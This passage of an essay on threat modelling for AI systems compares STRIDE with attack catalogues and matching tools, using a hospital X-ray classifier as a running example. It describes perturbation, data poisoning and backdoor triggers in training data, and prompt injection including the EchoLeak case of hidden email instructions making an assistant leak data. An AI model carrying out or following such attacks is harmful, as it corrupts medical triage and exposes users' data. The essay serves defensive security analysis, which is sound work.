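| Backdoor | Control of training that the hospital has outsourced | Does not apply | The hospital trains the model itself |
| Exploitation of software dependencies | A flaw in ordinary software that the attacker can reach | Applies | The intake service opens files from two outside sources |

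The perturbation entry has four variants. In one, the attacker produces so many false alarms that nobody can pick out the real ones. An analyst who worries only about urgent X-rays being marked routine could easily miss this variant. If someone altered a few dozen routine X-rays so that the classifier rated them urgent, a patient with a collapsed lung would have to wait behind all of them. The hazard is the same as if that patient's X-ray had been marked routine, but the attacker never touches the patient's image.

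Perturbation remains a threat even though outsiders can't query the hospital's classifier. Marshall and colleagues explain that an attacker can train a separate model, find changes that fool it, and then use the same changes against the hospital's, where they often work too. The attacker still needs to reach the scanner, but can do the rest elsewhere.

The entry for targeted poisoning describes countermeasures as well as the threat. One is to measure how the training data varies from day to day and raise an alert when it shifts. Another is to reject new examples that make the trained model perform worse. A hospital without a machine-learning security specialist would probably not think of the second.

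The analyst can't tell from the diagram whether the supply-chain entry applies. The diagram shows the training job receiving only labelled X-rays, but developers often adapt a model that someone else has trained on general images, so the analyst has to ask the data scientist whether the hospital did this. If it did, the entry applies, and the diagram needs another external entity and another flow. In this case, the analyst has used the catalogue to find a gap in the same diagram that a STRIDE analyst would have worked from.

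The hospital's model could still contain a backdoor, even though the backdoor entry was rejected. Marshall and colleagues describe a backdoor as the work of a malicious company that trains the model for a customer. The hospital has no such company, so the rejection is correct for that entry. But in NIST's taxonomy, an attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Someone at the supplier could add a small mark to some images and label them all routine. Anyone who later put that mark on an X-ray at the scanner could send an urgent case to the back of the queue.

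An analyst may therefore reach a different conclusion about the same attack depending on whose definition they use. With Microsoft's poisoning entry, the analyst would still consider the hospital's supplier but would not be prompted to consider a trigger. This matters for testing because a model with a backdoor can perform well on test images that lack the trigger. Recording the rejection as "no outsourced training" is safer than recording it as "no backdoors".

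The last entry, on software dependencies, applies to almost any system, so the hospital learns little from it until someone lists the programs that open the image files and checks those programs for known flaws.

### Late entries and general entries

A catalogue can include only attacks that somebody has already thought of and made public, and it may add them late. NIST's index has included prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into text that a language model reads, since March 2025. MITRE added it to its general ATT&CK catalogue only on 13 October 2026, according to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. A team that relied on ATT&CK alone would have had no such entry for at least a year and a half after NIST's index included it. This is a harsh test because ATT&CK is not primarily a catalogue of attacks on AI, but many companies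 run language models inside ordinary networks.

Publishers can reply that they revise their catalogues. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month, has made it easier for outsiders to submit attacks, and has begun to publish rapid reports on major incidents. One project with industry partners helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

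Revising a catalogue helps with attacks that are already public, provided that users check the new releases, but not with attacks that their inventors keep secret. A hospital that finished its lookup in September 2025 would have considered 66 ATLAS techniques and would now be missing at least 35. If it kept a record, it could check only the additions and any entries that MITRE had changed. CyberDefenders also advises noting which release was used. Revisions can take longer than planned. NIST intended to update its taxonomy every year, but the draft of the next edition appeared 20 months after the last one.

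Catalogue entries are also general, because their writers can't know the design of every system. More specialised lists can help somewhat. NIST separates predictive from generative systems, so the hospital can skip attacks on chatbots. The draft edition also treats agents separately.

But a narrower list also leaves more out. Vassilev's talk leaves flaws in the underlying computer platform to other standards, and the taxonomy excludes failures that involve no attacker. A hospital that used only NIST's list could miss a ransomware attack on the image archive. It could add ATT&CK to cover such attacks, but the part of ATT&CK for company networks contains 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), far more entries to check than the 60 pairings in the hospital's STRIDE analysis.

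The objection that nobody can judge whether an attack applies without knowing the system's design has no similar reply. Four of the five answers in the table depend on who supplies, maintains or trains what, and the fifth depends on which software opens the files. Von der Assen and colleagues accept this limit in their own tool, which suggests threats from the assets in a diagram, but the user must decide which are relevant. A team that starts from a catalogue still needs a description of its system, and errors in that description will affect the answers.

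### Intel's argument about scale

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel accept that a team can map a known attack onto its product, but they object to searching the product again for every new attack. To show that an attack is possible, the defender must find a vulnerability for each of its steps, and those findings are often too specific to reuse.

The search also has to cover every place where people build or run the system. An AI product may involve several cloud services, each with its own hardware and software, and a vulnerability in one may be dangerous only when combined with one in another. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that defenders can see little or nothing of some of these places. Most companies can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so they use datasets and models from other companies.

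A rough calculation shows how the work could grow. Suppose an attack has four steps and the defender has to look for each one in three places: the supplier's computers, the hospital's training computers and the service that sorts new X-rays. That makes up to 12 checks per attack, or up to 684 for 57 attacks, the number of case studies in ATLAS. Each new attack adds up to 12 more checks, and each new place adds up to 228.

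The real number would be lower, because many steps concern only one place and many attacks share steps. Once the hospital establishes that no outsider can query the classifier or see its outputs, it can rule out model stealing, membership inference and model inversion by outsiders for the same reason. An analyst who records the answers by precondition as well as by attack avoids much of the repetition that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe. A hospital with a single classifier could manage a short list, such as NIST's 15 attacks on predictive systems, even without this shortcut.

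The argument is stronger for a product built from many services from different companies. An agent that reads email, searches documents and calls other programs gives an attacker many more routes, and the catalogues are quickly adding attacks on agents. Examining the product only once, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose, would save the most work in such cases.

Their point about visibility is harder to address with either approach. The hospital can't search the supplier's computers for the steps of a known attack or draw an accurate data-flow diagram of them. With either approach, it has to rely on assumptions about the supplier and on its own checks of each delivery.

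## Combining the two: matching a system description against a catalogue

STRIDE analysts consult threat trees, which are lists of past attacks, and analysts who start from a catalogue soon have to ask about the system itself, such as who supplies the hospital's images. Because the methods already overlap, some researchers have combined them. The team first describes its system, and that description determines which catalogue entries the team examines.

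This joins the engineers' knowledge of their own system to the catalogue writers' knowledge of attacks.

Even a rough description can help a team choose between catalogues. The Shostack + Friends blog suggests the BIML ARA, a risk analysis that concentrates on training, for teams that train a language model. The blog describes ATLAS as more relevant to teams that operate a language model or call someone else's. By the same reasoning, a hospital that both trains and runs its classifier needs a catalogue that covers both stages.

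Choosing individual catalogue entries requires a more detailed system description. ThreatFinderAI uses the asset types in a diagram, while Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use a record of what an attacker could do to each asset.

### ThreatFinderAI

A user of ThreatFinderAI first names the most important asset and the security property that matters most for it, such as the confidentiality of customer data. The user then draws the system in an ordinary diagram editor with the tool's 72 symbols. Each symbol has a machine-readable label giving its asset type, such as data, model or infrastructure.

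The tool collects these labels and looks them up in data from ENISA's report, the OWASP AI Exchange or ATLAS. For example, a training set from an untrusted party could bring up data poisoning. The user reviews the suggestions, adds the relevant ones to the threat model, and can then ask for countermeasures.

The tool can't suggest threats to assets that are missing from the diagram. Von der Assen and colleagues therefore advise users to draw the system's whole lifecycle, including the parts that other companies run. A team that uses a ready-made model should still draw the collection of the data it was trained on. A hospital analyst who followed this advice would have asked where the classifier's starting model came from and added the missing public image model to the X-ray diagram.

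A case study at a legal advisory company shows how much the user has to decide. The company wanted to know whether a language model could draft its objection letters, and its main concern was the confidentiality of customer data. A specialist in cloud systems drew the design, and the tool found ten assets. It displayed the four relevant to confidentiality: customer information, case files, and the model's prompts and outputs.

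The team concentrated on customer information, for which the tool suggested six threats. Because the company would not train a model on this data, the team removed the threats that arise during development. Three remained: customer data could leak through the prompt, sensitive data could appear in the output, or someone could steal the data from the customer database. The company already faced the third threat before it considered a language model, so the team prioritised the other two.

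One of these decisions, to set aside the case files because they belonged to another company, nearly led the team to miss a problem. A letter might reproduce copyrighted text from those files. The team noticed this only because the threat of sensitive data in the output also covered copyrighted text. It estimated that a legal dispute would cost 200,000 to 300,000 Swiss francs.

The choice of catalogue was also somewhat arbitrary. The specialist had never used the OWASP AI Exchange but picked it because they were familiar with other OWASP projects.

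A hospital should take particular care over the first step, naming its main concern. It may well name confidentiality, and the tool would then highlight threats to patients' privacy. But the hazard in the X-ray example is that an urgent case waits behind routine ones, which results from threats to integrity and availability. The tool still offers the full list, though a hurried user may not look at it.

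### Trials of ThreatFinderAI

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a real platform for collecting clinical data and training models on it. Four experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, first produced a threat model without the tool. They examined ten areas of concern and listed 44 threats. The tool's data contained 96 threats, including all 44.

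Seven other people, none with a background in security, then watched a video tutorial, received a description of the platform and built their own threat models with the tool. The experts judged that four of them had found every relevant threat. These were two data scientists, a person with a degree in software systems, and a pharmacist who had little or no understanding of AI and had struggled to identify the assets. The other three had degrees in software systems, information systems and law.

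A pharmacist matched a list drawn up by four specialists, which is encouraging, but the comparison is not independent. The experts compiled their threat information from industry reports and academic literature, and the tool's data come from the same kind of material, so one would expect the larger collection to contain most of the smaller one. If an attack on the platform was missing from the literature, the experts' list and the tool could both have lacked it, and the trial would still have counted as a complete success.

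Success was also easier than it sounds, because a participant could find every threat on the experts' list by accepting all 96 suggestions, even though fewer than half of them were on it. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones each person kept. They also didn't ask a similar group to do the task without the tool, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the tool and how much to the participants' own ability.

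Participants also rated how easy the tool was to use, on a standard scale from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 45 to 85 and averaged about 62.

An outside test gave a less favourable result. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied ThreatFinderAI and two other methods to a smaller company's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. They analysed the four processes that use a language model and compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for such applications, one of which did not apply to this system.

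| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | No | No | No |
| Too much freedom for the model to act | No | No | No |
| Leaks of the system's own instructions | No | No | No |
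| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Excessive use of computing resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three methods start from a data-flow diagram and use prepared lists of threats, and they all missed the same five risks. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, none had symbols and threat entries for supply-chain parts such as third-party machine-learning libraries. If a part has no symbol, analysts can't look up its threats, just as if they had forgotten to draw it.

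The real coverage may have been somewhat better than the table suggests, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues counted a risk as covered only when a threat clearly corresponded to it. They also studied only one system. Because they tested the methods against OWASP's published list of ten risks, they could not find threats missing from both the methods and the list.

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and rated ThreatFinderAI highest of the three, although none of them had used it. One singled out data leaking through cloud services and said, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own."

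### Intel's record of capabilities

ThreatFinderAI can flag data poisoning because the diagram contains a training set, but it leaves the user to work out whether an attacker could reach that set. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose that the team work this out first and record the answer in machine-readable form.

The team goes through each stage of the system's life, from collecting data to running the model, and notes which of the eight types of asset exist there. For each weakness, it records which of the nine capabilities an attacker would gain over which asset. People who know little about attacks on AI can do this part. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a hardware specialist who finds that disturbing a chip could briefly change the running model's weights. The specialist only has to record that change, and somebody else can later discover that it makes a perturbation attack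 possible.

The team records assumptions about outside components in the same form. The hospital can't inspect how the developers of its public image model trained it, but it can write down how much control an attacker might have had over the weights. Each assumption needs a reason, which might be the producer's reputation, records of the model's origin, or the fact that many researchers have studied it. A model from an anonymous account would deserve less trust. If the hospital builds a second product on the same image model, it can reuse these assumptions after checking that the reasons still hold.

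Separately, specialists build a knowledge base of attacks. Each entry gives the weakest capability the attacker needs over each asset. The entries don't mention any particular product, so different teams can share them.

A program can then compare the knowledge base with the team's record. In plain pseudocode, the rule is:

```
for each attack in the knowledge base:
    for each asset and capability the attack requires:
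        search the record for that capability, or a stronger one,
        over the same asset
    if the search succeeded for every requirement:
        mark the attack "in scope"
        list the weaknesses and assumptions that make it possible
    otherwise:
        mark the attack "out of scope"
        write down which requirement was not met
```

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define "stronger" by specifying which capabilities include which others. They made these rules deliberately cautious. For example, they assume that anyone who can change a whole dataset at will can also read it. This may not be true of every system, but an analyst can more easily remove a capability that doesn't apply than notice one that is missing.

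### A backdoor with two possible attackers

According to the knowledge base's entry for backdoor attacks, the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the finished model's inputs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use a classifier that blocks offensive advertisements to show why both are necessary. An attacker who has poisoned the classifier's training data gains nothing if they can't afford advertising space.

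An attacker could get the trigger into the training data by publishing a poisoned dataset and waiting for the victim to use it, or by breaking into the victim's data storage. Tampering with a software library that alters images just before training gives the attacker the most freedom, because nobody normally reviews those temporary copies. Submitting poisoned images to a system that collects data requires the least access, since the attacker doesn't have to read or change anyone else's images. The entry therefore requires only the ability to contribute data, which an attacker using any of the other routes also has.

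This could help the hospital connect problems that different people find. Suppose a routine security check reveals a flaw in the library that prepares X-rays for training. A software engineer might consider it ordinary, but once they record that an attacker could use it to change training data, the rule will flag it as meeting half of the requirements for a backdoor.

The same pooling of information can also produce a false match. In the X-ray example, two people each have one of the capabilities that a backdoor requires.

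| Possible attacker | Capability over the training set | Capability over new X-rays | Backdoor possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the data supplier | Contribute | None | No |
| Technician who maintains the scanner | None | Make limited changes | No |
| Both in one pooled record | Contribute | Make limited changes | Yes |

The supplier's employee can add images with a trigger mark to the training set but probably can't put the mark on a new patient's X-ray. An employee who came to the hospital as a patient could wear a small metal object that showed up in the image, but this would delay only their own treatment. The technician can alter new X-rays but can't train the classifier to respond to the mark. The published rule would still report that the hospital faces a backdoor attack, because it searches the whole record for each requirement without checking that one attacker has both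 capabilities.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell teams to consider attackers with different levels of access, such as insiders and remote attackers, and to record separately what each could gain. Teams are then supposed to use these records when they match attacks. But the entries in the written procedure contain only an asset and a capability, so a programmer who followed it literally would lose track of which attacker each entry applied to. The hospital could avoid this by adding the attacker to each entry and running the rule once per attacker.

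Running the rule on the pooled record afterwards would still be worthwhile, because the employee and the technician might cooperate, or an intruder might steal access from both. The hospital could list such a match as a threat that requires two attackers and give it lower priority than one a single person could carry out.

The rule can also miss an attack if the entry lists a requirement that the attack doesn't need. Suppose the supplier's employee labels every X-ray that shows a pacemaker as routine. The classifier might learn to treat a pacemaker as a sign that a case can wait. Some patients already have this trigger, so the employee would never have to alter a new X-ray. The rule would still mark the backdoor entry as out of scope, because the entry requires an attacker who can change inputs. The hospital would find the attack only if the knowledge base had another entry for poisoning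 that works without changed inputs. For a safety team, missing an attack is worse than a false match, which only takes time to review.

### Attacks missing from the knowledge base

The rule can find only attacks that someone has entered in the knowledge base. The AI-as-a-Service framework, one of the methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested, had this problem. It combines STRIDE with older attacks on machine-learning models, and it did not identify prompt injection in a system that reads e-mails from outsiders.

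A team that relies entirely on the match therefore gives up the main advantage of starting from the system, which is the chance to find an unpublished attack. It can keep some of that advantage by reading its own record before running the rule. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that some risks are obvious at that stage. If a weakness lets someone read the stored dataset, the team doesn't need a catalogue to see that the data could be stolen. A safety engineer who reads that a technician can change new X-rays can work out that an urgent case might get the wrong label.

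In 2025, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had written a program to do the matching but were still building the knowledge base. They demonstrated the method on a document-search system and a coding assistant, but did not count missed threats or compare the results with those of another method.

The vocabulary of nine capabilities may also need to be extended for AI agents, which can do much more than return an answer. In the coding assistant example, an attacker publishes a malicious software package with the same name as one of a company's internal packages. The assistant adds the name to a project without specifying the company's private source, and the build process downloads the attacker's package. The attack requires, among other things, the ability to trigger the build process. Running a program is not one of the nine capabilities, so the attack does not fit the standard form that automatic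 matching relies on.

High scores for such methods need careful reading. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) links 24 attack variants, collected from 45 publications, to the assets of a language-model system. The thesis reports a "completeness score" of 0.93 out of 1 for a real model, Mistral Small 3.1. This means that the real system fully contained six of the scheme's seven asset types, not that the analysis found 93% of the threats.

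### The order of work in practice

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining their method with catalogues such as ATLAS where possible, but don't say which should come first. A team can analyse its system and then use a catalogue to check for omissions, as air-traffic security experts have done. It can also start with the catalogue and examine the system to decide which entries apply.

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of ordinary practice. It is based on interviews in 2022 and 2023 with 13 people from seven large organisations in sectors such as finance, energy and transport. The study was not about AI, and most interviewees were advocates of threat modelling. It did not include organisations that had tried threat modelling and given up.

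These organisations generally started with the system. A session usually opened with an introduction to threat modelling, from a few slides to a talk of about 45 minutes. The developers, an architect and someone from the security team then drew the system, most often as a data-flow diagram. This could take a while because the documentation was rarely up to date. Finally, they used STRIDE loosely to look for threats, without necessarily working through the table of elements and categories. Sessions usually ended when nobody could think of another threat or the group had covered every element.

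Verreydt and colleagues do not describe a separate step in which teams checked their results against a published catalogue. But the organisations wanted to reuse their own knowledge, including attack scenarios and types of attacker from earlier sessions. This would in effect give them a private catalogue to consult during the analysis.

The participants seem to have relied on people for the final check. One thought that developers could do the work themselves after seeing it once, except for the "last 5%" that security experts would notice. Two others wanted incident responders to attend because they know which weaknesses attackers are using, but the responders rarely had time. A published catalogue might partly make up for their absence.

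One participant said that teams that had seen worked examples in training tended to repeat them and could overlook other threats. At that point, the participant said, "you can also just give them a checklist." The same could happen to a team that read 100 ATLAS techniques before diagramming its system, which is a reason not to introduce a list too early.

Several recent methods for AI systems also describe the system before looking for threats. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a proposal for using language models to help with threat modelling, begins with a data-flow diagram. The team then looks for threats with ATLAS, OWASP's ten risks or STRIDE, and records each threat against the attack descriptions in ATLAS. Microsoft's current guidance starts with assets and then refers to OWASP's list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool that scans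 a program's code for signs of an AI agent, such as stored memory or connections to a language model. The tool assigns what it finds to the layers of MAESTRO, a framework for threats to AI agents, before looking for threats in each layer.

An older version of OWASP's AI Exchange used the opposite order. It told readers to go through its list of threats and decide from each one's described impact whether it applied. For instance, if the training data contained no information about individuals, they could skip the threat of someone identifying people in it. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, from the current version, focuses more on the system. For AI agents, it tells readers to ask whether the model can trigger actions, whether untrusted data comes in and whether data can be sent out. It also limits the guide to threats against AI assets and refers readers elsewhere for other threats.

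Checking a catalogue last also has a drawback, because much of it may repeat what the team has already found. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, reports from client work that engineers can spend an afternoon on an AI catalogue, keep arriving at threats they already had from STRIDE, and then lose interest. Dandy's firm promotes its own shorter list, so it has a commercial reason to criticise long ones, but the complaint is plausible. A hospital that has finished its 60 STRIDE pairings could save time by skipping catalogue entries on stolen passwords and servers flooded with traffic, and reading those on training data and models.

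None of these accounts compares the two orders on the same AI system. Starting with the system seems the better default, because the team can think about its own design before other people's examples narrow its attention. But the team should return to the diagram if the catalogue check reveals something the diagram left out. For instance, the public image model found through the supply-chain entry needs its own STRIDE pairings, which the hospital's analyst would never consider if the catalogue check were the last step.

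Teams also care about how the results fit into their other work. The developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their task tracker. A participant in the Dutch study had considered automatically creating a task for every threat, but worried that a tool might create ten thousand.

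## Can STRIDE find attacks peculiar to machine learning?

A team that has analysed its own system needs a threat catalogue only if that analysis is likely to miss something. STRIDE's six categories come from flaws in ordinary software, and none explicitly covers a model that gives a wrong answer while every program works as intended. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Adam Shostack wrote that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis by analysts without special training to uncover perturbation attacks. He had run Microsoft's threat-modelling programme and helped write the company's 2006 article on STRIDE, so he had no obvious reason to underrate the method. But he was giving his professional judgement and cited no experiment.

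### Why an analyst might get no prompt

Analysts using STRIDE look for violated security properties, but a perturbation attack need not violate any of these properties as software engineers usually understand them. Kumar and colleagues say that it does not break traditional rules of access. The attacker prepares an altered image elsewhere and submits it as any other user would. They say the same of six more of their 11 attacks, including data poisoning, model stealing and membership inference. They do list perturbation as an attack on integrity, but they define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, and an attacker who submits their own altered image has not modified it.

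Something similar could happen at the hospital. Suppose a patient who wants to be seen sooner tapes a piece of metal to their chest, and the classifier wrongly labels the resulting image an emergency. Another patient, who has a collapsed lung, then waits longer. The scanner is genuine, nobody has altered the file, and the first patient had an appointment, so an analyst could work through all 60 STRIDE pairings without thinking of this attack.

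If STRIDE covers only violated properties, and perturbation violates none, STRIDE won't lead an analyst who doesn't already know about perturbation to consider it. The argument therefore depends on what analysts know. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises two earlier interview studies that found little such knowledge. In one, of 28 organisations, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. In the other, 72 participants had low awareness of security and privacy threats because their work prioritised functionality. Both studies are several years old, and more engineers have probably heard of perturbation by now, but they will lack the same knowledge whenever a new kind of attack appears.

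The argument is much weaker for data poisoning. The training set is a data store, so an analyst using STRIDE would consider tampering with it, and would need no special knowledge to see that false labels could spoil the training. Membership inference is harder to find. STRIDE would lead the analyst to consider information disclosure at the inference service, but they would probably look for leaked X-rays. To find the attack, they would need to know that an unusually small error on an example can reveal that it was in the training set, and no list of security properties contains that fact.

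System-first analysis may therefore find fewer unpublished attacks than its supporters hope. It can help an analyst find attacks that follow from who has access to what, but probably not attacks that depend on an undiscovered weakness in how models learn. A catalogue wouldn't contain attacks of the second kind either.

### Microsoft's "traditional parallels"

One answer is that attacks on machine learning are familiar attacks in a new form. Marshall and colleagues, in their 2019 guidance, gave each of the 11 attacks on Microsoft's list at least one "traditional parallel" in conventional security. Several of these parallels are STRIDE categories.

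| Attack | Microsoft's traditional parallel | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted perturbation | Remote elevation of privilege | Elevation of privilege |
| Perturbation that causes random misclassification | Temporary denial of service | Denial of service |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Denial of service by an authenticated user | Denial of service |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Information disclosure |
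| Model stealing | Read-only tampering or information disclosure, with a question mark | Unclear |
| Membership inference | Data privacy | None |
| Reprogramming | Abuse of the service | None |

The parallels are reasonable to a reader who already knows the attacks. Marshall and colleagues classify targeted perturbation as elevation of privilege because the attacker now controls the model. An analyst who didn't know the attacks would have to start from the STRIDE category and work out which attacks belong to it. Asked about elevation of privilege at the inference service, they would think of stolen administrator accounts or a software flaw that lets an outsider run commands, but would have no reason to think of changing a few pixels. Even Marshall and colleagues say in their description of perturbation that the result isn't necessarily elevation of privilege, though they then give that as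 the parallel.

The other entries also fit STRIDE somewhat awkwardly. "Read-only tampering" makes little sense if tampering means changing something. Marshall and colleagues treat membership inference as a privacy issue rather than a security issue. A hospital security team that kept strictly to STRIDE might therefore leave it out, although it can reveal a patient's diagnosis.

Other analysts have classified perturbation differently. The Embrace The Red blogger found most machine-learning attacks easy to map to STRIDE but had trouble with perturbation, calling it spoofing in the main text and tampering in the appendix. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* puts adversarial examples under tampering, and prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. Together with Microsoft's two parallels, these classifications put perturbation in four of the six categories.

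This disagreement does little harm in itself, because a team can defend against a threat without agreeing on its category. A supporter of STRIDE could even argue that four suitable categories give an analyst four chances to think of the attack. But all these writers knew about the attack before they chose a category, so their tables can't show that the categories would have led them to it.

An analyst can fit almost any attack into STRIDE's broad categories once somebody has described it, but classifying an attack is different from finding one. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) concerns the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. It argues that STRIDE does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning, yet it adopts a taxonomy that assigns all 38 of the protocol's listed threats to STRIDE categories. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) reinterprets each STRIDE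 category for language models, then links the results to attacks from its own literature review.

### Questions about the model

Microsoft's review questions are a better reply, because some could lead an analyst to an unfamiliar attack. For example, an analyst who had never heard of perturbation could start from the question about refusing service to legitimate users and work back to the inputs that might cause this.

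Other questions, such as the one about membership inference, name the attack. Marshall and colleagues also ask whether developers train with adversarial examples, a question that only makes sense to someone who knows what those are. Some questions could mislead a beginner. For example, reviewers ask whether the team has defined a well-formed input and checks for it, but a perturbed X-ray would pass that check because it is still a valid X-ray file.

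Shostack thought a good diagram could replace some of the questions. Analysts who include the training data in it will see whether that data comes from users. He noticed that three of the eight questions about harm to customers were about trolling or bad publicity, and thought this reflected Microsoft's experience with Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to be offensive. Even questions about outcomes tend to come from attacks their writers remember.

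STRIDE-AI adapts STRIDE in another way, by counting a model as unavailable when its outputs are useless. A team could also add perturbation to its threat trees, though its analysts would then be looking up a known attack. These changes would probably work, but they give analysts the special training that Shostack said was needed.

### Who can alter an X-ray?

Knowing about an attack can also lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion about a particular system. In Kumar and colleagues' example of perturbation, adding noise to an X-ray changes the model's prediction from normal to abnormal. They say this requires no special privileges, because an attacker can prepare the noise offline and then query the model legitimately.

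Shostack sketched such a system and disagreed. An attacker might get an X-ray from Instagram and add noise to it at home. But to affect the analysis, they would need write permission to put the altered file back into the store of clinical images. He also considered the alteration tampering in the traditional sense, and called the column about access a "poster child" for the value of diagrams.

Each side is right about a different system. If a website lets anyone upload an X-ray and receive a diagnosis, an attacker needs no special privileges. The hospital's classifier receives images only through the intake service and the archive, so Shostack's objection applies there. The version of Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy on Microsoft's website keeps the "No" but leaves out the sentence about special privileges.

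The hospital's diagram shows where an attacker could alter an X-ray. Before an X-ray reaches the inference service, it passes through the scanner, flow 1, the intake service, flow 3, the archive and flow 8. If the scanner signed every X-ray and the inference service checked the signature, the hospital would detect a change made at any of the five points after the scanner. The hospital would still have to protect the scanner and watch for objects placed in front of it.

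A STRIDE analyst who did not know about perturbation could have found the same six places and might have recommended the same signature. But they would probably have imagined a crude change, such as swapping two patients' images, and might have assumed that a change too small for a radiologist to see could not matter. The hospital learns from the catalogue that such a change can matter. Otherwise, it might secure the archive but never test the model on altered images. It also needs the diagram to see who could make the change, or it might try to make the model resistant to noise and leave the archive open.

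### STRIDE and language models

Prompt injection is a newer test of the argument. As with perturbation, an attacker can use permitted access, such as a chat window or an ordinary email, and the harm comes from how the model handles the input.

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to an LLM-based health assistant in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025). They found prompt injection, but they had first compiled a list of attacks from ATLAS, OWASP and conventional security, and they say they identified threats mainly from that list. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a follow-up on the same assistant, describes the list as based on the STRIDE analysis, but in the original paper the list came first. Nothing in the original paper suggests that STRIDE alone would have found prompt injection.

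STRIDE did help them find two places where prompt injection could occur, the flow from the user to the web application and the language model itself. This suggested that security staff could filter incoming prompts and data scientists could train the model to reject malicious ones.

The analysis also depended on how Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the model in their diagram. They ran it on their own computers and drew it as a process, so all six STRIDE categories applied. If they had used another company's model over the internet, they say, they would have drawn it as an external entity and considered mainly spoofing and repudiation. Since they classified prompt injection as tampering, STRIDE would then have led them to look for it only at the data flows, not at the model.

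Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues come closer to testing what STRIDE misses. Of the three methods they compared, only the AI-as-a-Service framework, which is based on STRIDE, failed to identify prompt injection. ADMIn lists the attack, and ThreatFinderAI uses outside catalogues.

The STRIDE-based framework did better on data poisoning. Its list of attacks has no explicit entry for poisoning, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues could still cover it under STRIDE's tampering category. Both results fit the argument about prior knowledge, because corrupted data falls naturally under tampering, whereas an analyst has to know how language models treat text to think of prompt injection.

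The evidence is limited, however. The framework included evasion, in which an outsider manipulates an input to change a model's behaviour, and a more generous judge might have counted that as prompt injection. STRIDE may not have caused the framework's other gaps, because the other two methods had the same ones. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not test plain STRIDE, and they knew OWASP's list before they began.

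Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report that their version of STRIDE correctly predicted indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions arrive in outside material such as a document. But they had built ATLAS and OWASP's list into their method, so this result doesn't show what STRIDE can find without a catalogue.

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Christian Schneider argues that STRIDE misses some attacks because analysts examine each component separately. In one such attack, EchoLeak, researchers showed that an e-mail with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak company data. Every component works as designed, so checking each one separately reveals no fault. He thinks analysts would see the problem if they applied STRIDE to the whole path from the e-mail to the leak. That seems right, but they would first need a reason to pick that path from all the possible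 ones.

Some designers have responded by adding to STRIDE. *ASTRIDE* (2025) covers attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, accepts that STRIDE may not always address threats unique to language models. He still recommends it for the system as a whole, but adds eight prompts for the parts that use a language model:

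- prompt injection
- hallucination
- treating the model as human
- answers that nobody can explain
- problems with training data
- over-reliance on the model
- missing security engineering
- bias

Shostack wants analysts to use the items on his list as prompts rather than categories, since a real threat may be hard to classify. The first item is the name of a known attack, so an analyst no longer needs to have heard of it. He reports no trial of the list. He designed it for teams that use language models, so the hospital would still need another source for attacks on its image classifier.

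## How many threats analysts miss when they work with STRIDE

Researchers have counted the threats that people miss when they use STRIDE, but only on ordinary software. In the first such trial, student teams missed nearly two thirds of the threats on a list they had in front of them. That proportion depends on what the researchers counted as a missed threat.

### Three meanings of "complete"

An analysis can be complete in the sense that the analyst has considered every element of the diagram. For the X-ray classifier, this means considering all 60 pairings of an element with a STRIDE category. A colleague can check this from the worksheet, but the analysis would pass even if the analyst had written "no threat" for every pairing.

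An analysis can also be complete against a reference list, when the analyst has reported every entry that applies to the system. Researchers measure this as recall, the share of the applicable threats on the list that the analyst found. If ten of NIST's attacks apply to the hospital and the analyst reports eight, recall is 0.8. Researchers usually also give precision, the share of reported threats that are valid. Someone who reports every attack imaginable will have high recall and low precision. The reference list may come from a book or from experts, as in the ThreatFinderAI trial, and recall does not account for threats missing from it.

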